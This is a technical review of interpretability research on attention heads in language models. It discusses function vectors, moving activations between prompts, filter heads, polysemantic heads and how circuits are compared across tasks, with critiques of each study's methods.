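Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found signals that do transfer. They used prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as words paired with their opposites. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the last position over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a consistent task, and inserted one head's average output. Heads that did most to restore the right answer across tasks formed the set $\mathcal A$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

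$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers made models perform the task on a single word, with no examples in the prompt. Across six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in other prompt formats, raising GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0% across 20 other templates.

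A function vector might work just by promoting words of the right kind, such as capital cities. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words. Accuracy fell from 48.2% with the real vector to 4.8% with the substitute for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so promoting these words explains much more of the effect for capitals.

Quirke used a function vector as a positive control, to check that the transfer method could detect a known signal. In Qwen, the vector raised success on comparison prompts from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make, but success stayed at 0.00 when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite. Quirke therefore distinguishes writing a task into a prompt that leaves it open from overriding a task the prompt already specifies.

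Function vectors can sometimes override a conflicting cue. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the text "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of "x". Adding the antonym vector increased the share of completions containing the antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%. But they added the vector again as the model generated each new token, and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that Quirke's intervention should have succeeded in Qwen.

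Quirke tested overriding separately in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation. Moving this signal between prompts raised the rate at which the model answered with the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94. The strongest random control reached 0.33. The models from the other two runs formed no such signal, though they also learned the task perfectly.

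Later work suggests that function vectors capture only part of how a model represents a task. Quirke cites a study by Opiełka and colleagues, which found that the heads that cause a model to perform a task are largely separate from those that represent the task consistently across contexts. Wessel's study of abstract rules also shows that a function vector can depend heavily on other heads to turn its signal into an answer.

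### Moving a rule without its tokens

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns of three arbitrary tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Yang and colleagues had described a three-stage circuit for this task, in which abstraction heads represent tokens as variables, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads recover the corresponding token.

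Wessel traced this circuit in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The transfer test moved activations from a donor prompt with ten examples into a target containing only the first two tokens of a new pattern. In Gemma, patching 16 of the 208 heads (7 induction and 9 retrieval) raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% for ABB. The same target could produce either pattern, depending on which rule the donor followed. Patching an equal number of random heads outside the circuit left accuracy at 0.5% for ABA and 8.5% for ABB.

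The donor and target had the same two tokens in the unfinished pattern, so some of the patched heads might have carried the answer token rather than the rule. Wessel checked this for the induction heads by using a shuffled-token donor, which follows the same rule with entirely different tokens. The table gives accuracy after patching only the induction heads:

| Model and rule | No patch | Donor with matching tokens | Shuffled-token donor |
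|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ABA | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma, ABB | 7.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama, ABA | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama, ABB | 1.0% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, ABA | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, ABB | 2.5% | 51.5% | 26.5% |

In Llama, changing the tokens made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the induction heads carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the specific tokens. Most of the effect remained in Gemma, but Qwen lost about half of it for ABB and nearly all of the small ABA effect.

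This control does not cover the retrieval heads. Patching retrieval heads alone gave only 17.5% accuracy for ABA in Gemma, and Wessel takes this as evidence that the full patch does more than insert an answer. The argument is less convincing for the other models, since the same patch gave 48% for ABA in Llama and 60% for ABB in Qwen.

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from 29 heads in Gemma. Adding the ABA vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same size gave 0%. Removing the retrieval heads reduced the 86% to 13%, but removing the induction heads reduced it only to 65%. The vector therefore replaces much of the induction heads' contribution but still depends on the retrieval heads to produce the token. These removals test which later components use the signal, a part of the role that transfer alone does not test.

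But Wessel multiplied the vector by 25. At its original size, the vector raised ABA accuracy to only 2%, and at 100 times that size its effect largely disappeared. The effect may therefore be partly artificial, as in the subspace illusion. The shuffled-token result is better evidence of a natural portable signal because it uses activations at their original size.

These experiments also write a rule into a prompt that does not specify one, so they do not conflict with Quirke's failed attempts to override an instruction. Wessel tested Gemma on a second task, continuing letter patterns such as "a b c" to "a b d". The same induction head (L14H0) and retrieval head (L18H6) mattered most, but the main abstraction heads differed. Moving activations between the two tasks would test whether the shared heads have the same role in both, but Wessel did not try this.

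### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found signals that can override an explicit request. Their prompts list several items and then ask the model to select one, such as the fruit. In Llama 3.3 70B, they identified 79 "filter heads", less than 2% of the model's heads, whose queries at the end of the prompt carry the selection criterion.

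Suppose the source prompt asks for a fruit, and the target prompt asks for a vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced only the filter heads' queries in the target with those from the source. If the queries carry the criterion, the model should choose the fruit in the target list. They made sure this answer differed from the original answers to both prompts, so the patch could not succeed by copying an answer from the source.

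The model chose the predicted item in 86.3% of tests, compared with 0% after patching random heads. Even when the source list contained no fruit, the rate was 80%. The queries must therefore carry more than a representation of one particular answer. They also carry some information about the answer's position in the source list, which caused some of the errors. Averaging the queries over versions of the source with the answer in different positions improved the results by 7 to 10 percentage points.

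Sen Sharma and colleagues selected these heads by training a mask to produce the desired switch on categories of objects. Good performance on more objects is therefore less informative than performance on other kinds of criteria:

| Criterion | Predicted item chosen |
|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country where a landmark is located | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
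| Word that rhymes | 4.1% |

Asking the model to recall the relevant facts before it read the list raised the figures to 67.0% for landmarks and 62.5% for nationalities. This fits the proposed role, since a query can select an item only if the item's key already contains the relevant property. In a further test, the researchers patched the queries and also swapped the keys of the predicted item and an unrelated one. The model then chose the unrelated item 78.3% of the time. The heads apparently match a criterion in the query with meanings in the keys, which may explain why they help little with rhymes.

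The signal also worked when moved between languages. In Gemma 2 27B, every combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave a success rate between 76% and 85%. Moving the signal from a single-line list to a bulleted one gave 80.5%. But when the question came before the list in both prompts, the rate dropped to 5.5%, even though the model still answered more than 99% of these questions correctly.

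Sen Sharma and colleagues explain this failure with a different mechanism. If the question comes before the list, the model can mark matching items as it processes them, then retrieve the marked item at the end. To test this in Llama, they replaced each item's representation with one from a neutral text, which removed any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. When they added the mark to a different item in the question-first prompts, the model tended to choose that item.

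They also tested whether filter heads play the same role in different tasks. Four of the tasks involved choosing a single match, the label of a multiple-choice option, the first match or the last match, and heads selected for one of these tasks generally worked in the other three. These heads did not work well for counting matches, which seems to depend less on filter heads. Removing the heads selected for each task lowered accuracy from 100% to 22.5% for choosing a single match but only to 89.8% for counting.

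Moving the criterion between tasks is a stricter test of functional reuse. If queries from a "find the fruit" prompt are moved into a prompt that asks for the number of vehicles, the model should return the number of fruits. Transfer mostly followed the overlap in useful heads, except in the tasks of choosing the first and last match. The heads for those tasks worked within each task and in the other selection tasks, but their queries transferred poorly. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these queries mix the criterion with task-specific information. If so, the same heads can filter in both tasks even though their activations are not interchangeable.

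Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads do not explain these results. Patching the queries of an equal number of function-vector heads in Llama produced the predicted item only 0.2% of the time. Only 7 of the 79 filter heads were also function-vector heads, and removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy only to 88.3%. Two kinds of task information that can be moved between prompts can therefore depend on mostly different heads.

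### What a failed transfer means

Failed transfer counts against the claim that an activation carries a request for a computation that works in other prompts, but many descriptions of heads don't imply that claim. A mover head's ability to copy comes from its weights, while its output contains a particular word. Moving that output from the sentence about Mary and John into another prompt would transfer "Mary", not the copying operation. A same-answer control would correctly identify this as answer transfer, but the head would still be a mover head. Researchers therefore need to predict what the activation contains before they can treat a failed transfer as evidence against the role.

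A real role can also depend on context. Testing filter heads only with the question before the list would give a result near zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model has no portable criterion. The criterion is portable in other prompts, but when the question comes first, the model has another way to find the answer. Testing only a few formats can therefore make a role look more portable than it is, or absent.

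The signal may also be spread across more heads than the experimenter moves. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one filter head was often too weak because other heads could counteract it. Quirke moved between one and five heads, whereas Todd and colleagues combined 10 to 100, depending on the model. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 heads for each of its Llama models, including one with only 3 billion parameters. Small models can also have portable signals. A few dozen filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 82.6% of the time on object categories, so the size of Quirke's models is not enough to explain the failures.

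In Quirke's positive controls, the function vector worked when the prompt left the task open, and an override worked in the tiny model through a direction in its residual stream. Neither control shows that the method could detect an individual attention head overriding an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, which is what most of the failed tests looked for. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that a portable state is absent. The filter heads are a closer positive case, but those experiments moved queries instead of outputs and selected the heads for their ability to transfer. A useful follow-up would select heads in the same way for Quirke's arithmetic prompts, then apply Quirke's controls to new prompts. If those heads failed to transfer the operation, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has no portable signal for it in its attention heads.

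A researcher could also use these explanations to defend a wrong hypothesis indefinitely, by always suggesting that another component interfered. Measuring the component the activation is supposed to affect, as well as the final answer, makes this harder. Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation redirects a particular later head's attention. If that attention changes as predicted but the answer stays the same, competition from later components is a reasonable explanation. If it does not change, even when the experimenter moves the activations of the whole proposed group of heads, the predicted connection has failed in that prompt. The researcher should then revise the role or limit it to the contexts where the connection works.

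## Shared components that do different jobs

A shared component can fail a role test on a second task for several reasons, and not all of them mean that it does an unrelated job there. Three differences between the tasks are easy to confuse:

| What differs between the tasks | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The content, but not the operation | In GPT-2 Medium, mover heads copy names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects. | Change what is at the attended position, and check that one rule predicts the output in both tasks. |
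| How later components use the output | Duplicate-token heads feed inhibition heads in IOI and content gatherers in Colored Objects. | Make the same change to the head's output in both tasks, and measure how each later component responds. |
| The operation itself | A head continues repeated sequences in some texts and attends to the preceding token in others. | Test a separate role in each context, then remove the output directions used in one and see whether the other behaviour survives. |

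An attention head is polysemantic only if it performs unrelated operations. Whether two operations count as unrelated depends on how the researcher describes them, and a head that applies one operation to varied content can easily seem to do several jobs.

Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". To identify them, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, took a token's representation after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's output-value matrix, and read off the logits. The head succeeded on a token if the next item scored higher than every other item in the sequence. It qualified as a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, letters, days and months.

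The representations of these sequences share a code for an item's position. Gould and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-1.4B's representations of numerals to predict the last digit. It also predicted the last digit of the position correctly for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. This suggests that the head applies one operation, moving to the next item, to different sequences rather than a separate operation to each. However, the code isn't perfectly separate from the sequence type. When the researchers combined the position of one token with the sequence type of another, the head did not always produce the right successor.

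### The same facts under different instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt states whether A connects to B, B to C, and A to C, where A, B, and C are invented names. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A to C through B. The other asks whether A connects directly to C. If the path exists but the direct connection does not, the two instructions require opposite answers.

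They followed three attention heads at increasing depths and one later point in the residual stream, all at the last position of the prompt. For each pair of sites they measured influence, and for each site they measured importance:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{z_j^{+}-z_j^{-}}{2\delta},\qquad P_i=m-m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

To measure influence, they pushed head $i$'s output two standard deviations each way ($\delta=2$) along a direction that separates the two instructions. $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the resulting positions of a later site $j$ along its own separating direction, also in standard deviations. Influence is how far $j$ moves per unit of movement at $i$. In the importance measure, $m$ is the logit difference, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is that difference after replacing site $i$'s activation with its average.

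Everything between the two sites recomputes during the influence measurement. Unlike path patching, it combines direct and indirect routes.

Changing the instruction changed these influences. From the path task to the direct-connection task in Falcon-H1-1.5B, the shallowest head's influence on the deepest head rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346, and its influence on the middle head changed from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

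Mohapatra and Bassett also asked whether influence reveals changes between tasks that importance misses. They calculated the angle between the vector of six influence values in one task and the corresponding vector in the other, then did the same with the four importance values. An angle of zero means that the values keep the same proportions. The influence vector rotated more than the importance vector in all four models they compared. The difference was 30.2° in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.8° in Falcon-H1-7B.

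This comparison is less informative than it seems. The residual-stream site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors, so their angles barely reflect the heads. With only the three heads included, the pattern is inconsistent:

| Model | Rotation of influence | Rotation of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.48° | 4.89° |
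| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.50° | 12.65° |

The confidence interval for the difference between the two angles includes zero in every model. In Gemma, the heads' relative influence hardly changed, although the absolute size of their influence could have changed. The study therefore doesn't show that influence is generally a more sensitive measure of a head's role than importance.

### Switching the task inside the model

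A second experiment by Mohapatra and Bassett shows more clearly what the heads do. They numbered the facts and asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They calculated the average difference between the two questions in the residual stream just before layer 12. This task vector covers the position of the number in the question and every later position. They used prompts where the two facts are both present or both absent, so the vector should not contain a particular answer.

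Adding the vector to a prompt about Fact 1, or subtracting it from one about Fact 2, switched the task in Gemma and Qwen. Both models gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the two questions had the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

Unlike the attention heads that Quirke tested, this edit overrides an explicit instruction. But it changes the whole residual stream at many positions, including that of the number that identifies the fact, so later layers may receive almost the same information as they would if the question had named the other fact.

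To find out which fact a head responds to, Mohapatra and Bassett compared its output when a fact was present with its output when the fact was absent. If $E_f$ is the average squared distance between the two outputs, then a fact's response share is

$$\text{share}_f=\frac{E_f}{E_1+E_2+E_3}$$

The written question asked about Fact 1 throughout, but after the edit the heads responded mainly to Fact 2:

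| Head | Response to Fact 1, before → after | Response to Fact 2, before → after | Rise in Fact 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, middle | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 78.9 points |
| Gemma, deepest | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 97.1 points |
| Qwen, middle | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 68.7 points |
| Qwen, deepest | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 91.8 points |

The edit also moved the pattern of influence closer to the one the other question normally produces. The squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

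Each of these two heads contributes little to the switch in the answer. The edit moved the logit difference by 17.96 in Gemma and 48.23 in Qwen. Restoring one head's output from the unedited run reversed 1.1% to 1.6% of this shift in Gemma and 0.6% to 1.4% in Qwen. These small effects don't refute the description of what the two heads respond to, because other heads may carry the same information.

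Heads outside the selected set were reassigned too. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head in both models on how far its response moved to the other fact, where 1 is a complete move. In the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

### Whether later heads use the output differently

A head that responds to another fact might still affect later components in the same way. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett perturbed the middle head along two directions related to the facts and recorded how the deepest head's output changed. If $\mathbf a_k$ is the change at the middle head for direction $k$ and $\mathbf b_k$ is the resulting change at the deepest head, the response map is

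$$M=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\mathbf b_k\mathbf a_k^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf a_k\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying a new change at the middle head by the map $M$ predicts the effect on the deepest head. For each prompt, they built one map for the unedited model and one for the edited model. They then replaced the middle head's output with its output from a prompt with one fact changed, and compared the predicted effects with the actual effects.

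| Prediction of the deepest head's response | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the model's current state | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current state instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma, which is good evidence that the relationship between the two heads depends on the task. In Qwen the reduction was only 5.0%, and even the better map did just 19% better than predicting no response, so it leaves out most of the relationship between the two heads. Both maps come from the same prompt as the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that a map measured on one prompt would work on another.

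A more direct test is to insert the same change in two contexts. Mohapatra and Bassett did this with versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on graph tasks. The models had to judge whether two connections were both present. At the middle head, they inserted the same vector, which represented a change in one connection, and varied only whether the other connection was present. When the other connection was absent, the change was irrelevant because the answer would be "false" either way.

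The deepest head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in the relevant context in Gemma, and 1.53 times in Qwen. Since the inserted vector was identical, the difference must come from later processing. But in Gemma, after subtracting the effect of scrambled vectors, the response was stronger in the relevant context for the B to C connection and slightly weaker for A to C.

### One role or two

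"Reads Fact 1" and "reads Fact 2" can both be described as one role, "reads the fact that the question asks for". This broader description is still testable, since it would be wrong if a head responded equally to every fact or always to the first. The response sizes in the table fit it well. For example, the middle head in Gemma responded to Fact 2 after the edit almost exactly as strongly as it had responded to Fact 1 before.

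An even simpler possibility is that these heads only pass on an answer computed elsewhere. The fact the question asks about determines the answer, so changing it always switches the answer between true and false. A head that passes on the answer would therefore respond to that fact and not to the other two, without reading any of them itself. This would also explain why nearly all the late heads behave the same way.

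Swapping the head's outputs between prompts could separate these possibilities. One prompt could ask about Fact 1, which is present, and another about Fact 2, which is absent. If the head represents "the requested fact is present" in the same form for both facts, its output from the first prompt should push the model toward "true" in the second. Varying the answer format would then help show whether the head represents the truth of the fact or the answer the model is about to give. If the output works only in prompts about the same fact, the head probably carries a signal specific to that fact, and the broad description misses a real difference between the signals for the two facts.

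The response maps in Gemma suggest that a later head uses the output differently across tasks. A reasonable interpretation of the study is that the heads perform the same operation on different content, with some change in how their output is used later. The study provides little evidence that the heads perform unrelated operations, although its title refers to task context shaping their roles.

### Unrelated jobs in one head

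Studying a head on a wide range of text gives better evidence of whether it performs unrelated operations. In 2023, researchers examined about five million attention patterns of one head in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers. In some contexts the head attended to the previous few tokens, in others it acted as an induction head, and in code it often attended from an indented line to one with a larger indent.

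To check that these patterns mattered, they built prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the marker that opens the text. They did this at one position at a time:

| Behaviour | Right token ranked first, normally | With the head's attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Matching a larger indent | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the preceding tokens | 100% | 80% |

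Redirecting the head's attention at other positions had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance on three tasks when the head is removed, because each behaviour was lost at the position where the researchers expected it. But the experiment doesn't identify what the head writes in each case or which later heads use it.

Gould and colleagues found that successor heads also copy words, complete acronyms, and predict a number larger than an earlier one. Predicting a larger number might be a by-product of moving forward in a sequence, but completing an acronym seems to be a separate operation.

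In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders on attention outputs to look for heads with unrelated roles throughout GPT-2 Small. They inspected the ten most prominent features for each head and estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. This figure depends on human judgement about which features belong together. A head that seemed to have only one role might also have had others outside its top ten features.

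*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does different jobs in different contexts. An earlier study had described the head as measuring the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and of years. For instance, the model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

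The researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs wherever it had a large effect on the residual stream. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours differed inside the head as well as in the words the researchers saw.

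A component's behaviour can be clear but apply to fewer inputs than it seems to. Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features they had examined showed this limit.

They also describe a head that seems to have a wide range of behaviours but is probably not polysemantic. An earlier study found that it selected answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it was also active in dialogue and sentiment classification. Its activations formed one continuous cloud. In the examples they examined, it always copied content from a position that the model had marked as relevant, although the features that marked it varied. Features for different kinds of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them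 close together.

As with copy suppression, one general operation seems to explain behaviour that could look like several jobs. But the evidence is weaker here. Luger and colleagues checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest, so they describe a single role as their best guess.

Polysemanticity is also different from superposition, although the two often occur together. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that this is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A head writes a vector in many dimensions, so it can put two signals in separate directions that later components can distinguish. A single MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later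 components would need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

### Several steps of one reasoning task

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for heads with several jobs within a single task. Their prompts give facts and rules about letters, such as a rule that derives D from A, and the model writes out a chain of deductions. They studied how the model decides at each step which known fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

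For each decision, researchers changed the relevant facts or rules and then restored the original activation of one head at a time. They labelled a head a reading head if restoring it at the changed text brought back the original choice, and a decision head if restoring it at the position just before the choice did so.

In Llama-3.1-8B, heads L10H1, L10H2 and L11H12 ranked among the top five for reading facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Head L17H24 was important for several decisions. In the Qwen models, the shared heads were mostly decision heads rather than reading heads. Nguyen and colleagues call all of these heads polysemantic.

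The reading heads may perform one operation that has been counted as several. The tests for "reading a rule" and "reading a rule's condition" both replace the letter in the condition of a rule that the model had used. A head that only passes on letters from relevant statements would do well on both tests, and probably on the test for facts. The rankings show that these heads matter at several steps, but not that they perform different operations there.

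The ablations have a similar limitation. Zeroing the top heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps almost to zero, while removing random heads did much less damage. Removing the heads for just one decision also had a large effect, but in Llama each of these ablations apparently removes the same three shared reading heads. The accuracy lost when the heads for choosing rules are removed could therefore come partly from losing the ability to read facts.

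A better test would change a fact and a rule separately, then trace the shared heads' output to the components that choose facts and those that choose rules. If the same signal affects both choices, the heads probably do a single reading job. If different parts of the output affect each choice, the case for separate jobs is stronger. The two choices could also use the same letter for different purposes, in which case the difference would be in how the letter is used later.

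### Opposite effects under one label

Researchers can also hide different roles by giving several heads one name. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026, not the Wang who described the IOI circuit) examined heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. The hidden rule might depend on whether a pair's sum exceeded 7, or on whether it was divisible by 3.

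Wang first selected candidate heads in three small Pythia models, choosing those whose direct effect on the answer depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then took pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules, patched each head's direct path to the answer, and divided the effect by the full difference between the prompts. Heads with an effect of at least 5% toward the right answer were "writers", and those with an effect of at least 5% away from it were "cancellers".

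The roles predicted the effect of setting each group to zero on 500 new prompts in each setting. Zeroing the writers always made the right label less likely relative to the wrong one, and zeroing the cancellers did the reverse. On one set of rules in Pythia-410M, zeroing the writers changed the log-probability difference by −0.25, zeroing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and zeroing both changed it by almost nothing. An experimenter who tested only the combined group might conclude that these heads don't matter.

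Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and rule family. The models did poorly on the tasks, though, with 55% to 61% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. The effect also depended on how Wang removed a group. Replacing writers with their average output, instead of zero, improved accuracy on one of the two rule families.

The opposing roles can distort comparisons between tasks, because a list of "important heads" can include many cancellers but few writers for one task and the reverse for another. Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting, ignoring whether the effect helped or hurt. Across all three models, the lists for the first family of rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the other family included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

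Some cancellers also seemed to have the opposite effect in another task. When Wang removed the cancellers that Pythia-410M used for the first family of rules while the model completed antonyms, the logit of the right word fell by 1.56, so the group was helping. Removing only the three cancellers for the other family had almost no effect (+0.03). Those three heads are also in the first group, so the large effect depends on that group's other three heads, either alone or in combination.

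As the negative mover heads in IOI showed, a head that switches from hurting to helping may be performing the same operation while attending to a different answer. The antonym test also measures only the right word's logit, whereas the rule tests compare two labels. Removing the heads might have lowered the logits of many words together without lowering the right word's logit relative to the others.

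The best-studied canceller, L11.H4, gets nearly all of its harmful effect from the labels in the examples. Shuffling the information it receives from different positions, while keeping its attention fixed, removed 82% of that effect in one family of rules and 52% in the other. Removing the head lowered the correct antonym's logit by only 0.069. Finding out whether the head's operation changes would require comparing what it does to the tokens it attends to in both tasks.

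Wang's selection method also differs from that of Todd and colleagues, who built function vectors from heads selected for a positive contribution. It is still unclear how many of those heads are cancellers.

### Testing a suspected polysemantic head

These studies suggest a procedure for deciding whether a shared head has more than one job.

1. **Split the inputs by context.** Collect cases from ordinary text where the head writes a large output, and group them by what it appears to read. Check whether the queries, keys and outputs form similar groups. Clusters are useful for suggesting contexts, but the directions with the most variation need not affect the model's behaviour.

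2. **Test a role in each context.** Write a separate role hypothesis for each context and test it there. Also test the broadest plausible description of a single role on examples that did not inspire it. "Does induction or measures line width" covers both contexts but adds no prediction about a new one.

3. **Separate the output directions.** For each context, find directions in the output that affect the later component named in the hypothesis. If the columns of $U_A$ are perpendicular unit vectors for context A, then the following operation removes that signal from an output $h$:

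$$h'=h-U_AU_A^{\top}(h-\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the head's average output in the context where the experimenter applies the removal. Kadem and Zheng note that using averages is less likely to create unusual activations than setting an output to zero. But for a head with two jobs, an average over both contexts could insert part of one job's signal into the other.

4. **Compare partial and complete removals.** Remove the whole head in each context, then remove only A's directions, only B's, and random sets of the same size.

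The results of the last step are most useful in combination:

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Removing the whole head disrupts both behaviours | The head matters in both contexts, but it could have one job or two. |
| Removing A's directions disrupts only A, and removing B's disrupts only B | The signals are separate, but they could still come from one operation on different content. |
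| Removing either set disrupts both behaviours | The contexts share a signal, or the chosen directions overlap. |
| Removing the whole head disrupts only one behaviour | The head is idle in the other context, or other heads compensate for its removal. |

A component can write in separate directions in two tasks without being polysemantic. A mover head writes different vectors for "Mary" and "green", and removing one need not affect the other, but the head is copying in both cases. Experimenters should therefore also vary the content within each task. If the directions differ as much between two names as between a name and a colour, the tasks probably differ only in content. If the jobs are unrelated, the head should follow different rules in each task for turning what it reads into what it writes.

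Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test for their three-behaviour head, in which its weights are split into three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original. No one has yet reported doing this for that head. A successful split would be good evidence that the original head does separate jobs, particularly if each new head also worked on examples not used to construct it.

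Grouping contexts by their visible words before these tests begin can make one job look like two. Luger and colleagues studied another head that, in 98% of sentences with five cities and a country, attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the others. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the apparently unrelated word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head's job in both cases is to detect places that don't belong together.

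## Different components that do the same job

A model may handle two tasks similarly even when its most important heads for one task are not the most important for the other. Merullo and colleagues found an example when they extended their comparison of IOI and Colored Objects to models larger than GPT-2 Medium. They compared the ten most important heads for each task. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large and none did in GPT-2 XL, yet several heads in XL behaved as mover heads on both tasks.

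The top-ten cut-off could explain much of this. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a list of ten covers less than 1% of them. If many heads share the work of copying, one of them can copy in both tasks but reach the top ten in only one, or in neither. An overlap of zero is also about what chance would produce, since two unrelated lists of ten would share 0.08 heads on average. We therefore can't tell from the count whether the role is spread over many heads or the two tasks have nothing in common. Finding mover heads in both tasks also doesn't show that the rest of the circuit recurs.

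Different heads can also have the same role. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some heads copy names in the IOI task only when the main name mover heads are removed. To find out whether different components do the same job in two tasks, researchers have to compare what the components can do as well as which ones each task uses.

### Cross-task faithfulness

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared circuits by running each one on the other's task. They defined a circuit as a set of connections, each leading from one head or MLP layer to a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of these. To run task A's circuit on task B, an experimenter:

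1. runs the model on counterfactual prompts for task B and saves the activations;
2. runs it on the original prompts for task B, letting the connections in A's circuit carry their current values while all other connections carry the saved ones;
3. measures performance on task B, for example by the logit difference.

Cross-task faithfulness is then

$$F_{A\to B}=\frac{m_A-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

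where $m$ is the full model's score on task B, $m_\varnothing$ is its score on the counterfactual prompts, and $m_A$ is the score with only A's circuit left running. If these are 3.0, 0 and 1.8, then A's circuit recovers 60% of the model's performance on B. Unlike the Jaccard index, the measure has a direction, because A's circuit may be able to run task B without the reverse being true.

For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They added three of the tasks to get pairs likely to share a mechanism, including versions of Greater-Than that use prices and number sequences instead of years. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks and scaled each result by how well the task's own circuit performed.

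Overlap was a fairly good guide overall. The correlation between cross-task faithfulness and the Jaccard index for components was 0.86, and using connections instead of components gave 0.83. Researchers who compare lists are therefore not measuring something irrelevant, and very high or very low overlap is informative. However, pairs with moderate overlap behaved quite differently from one another:

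| Circuit and the task it ran | Jaccard index for components | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than with prices and with sequences, each on the other | 0.64 | High in both directions |
| Naming a word's category, run on naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
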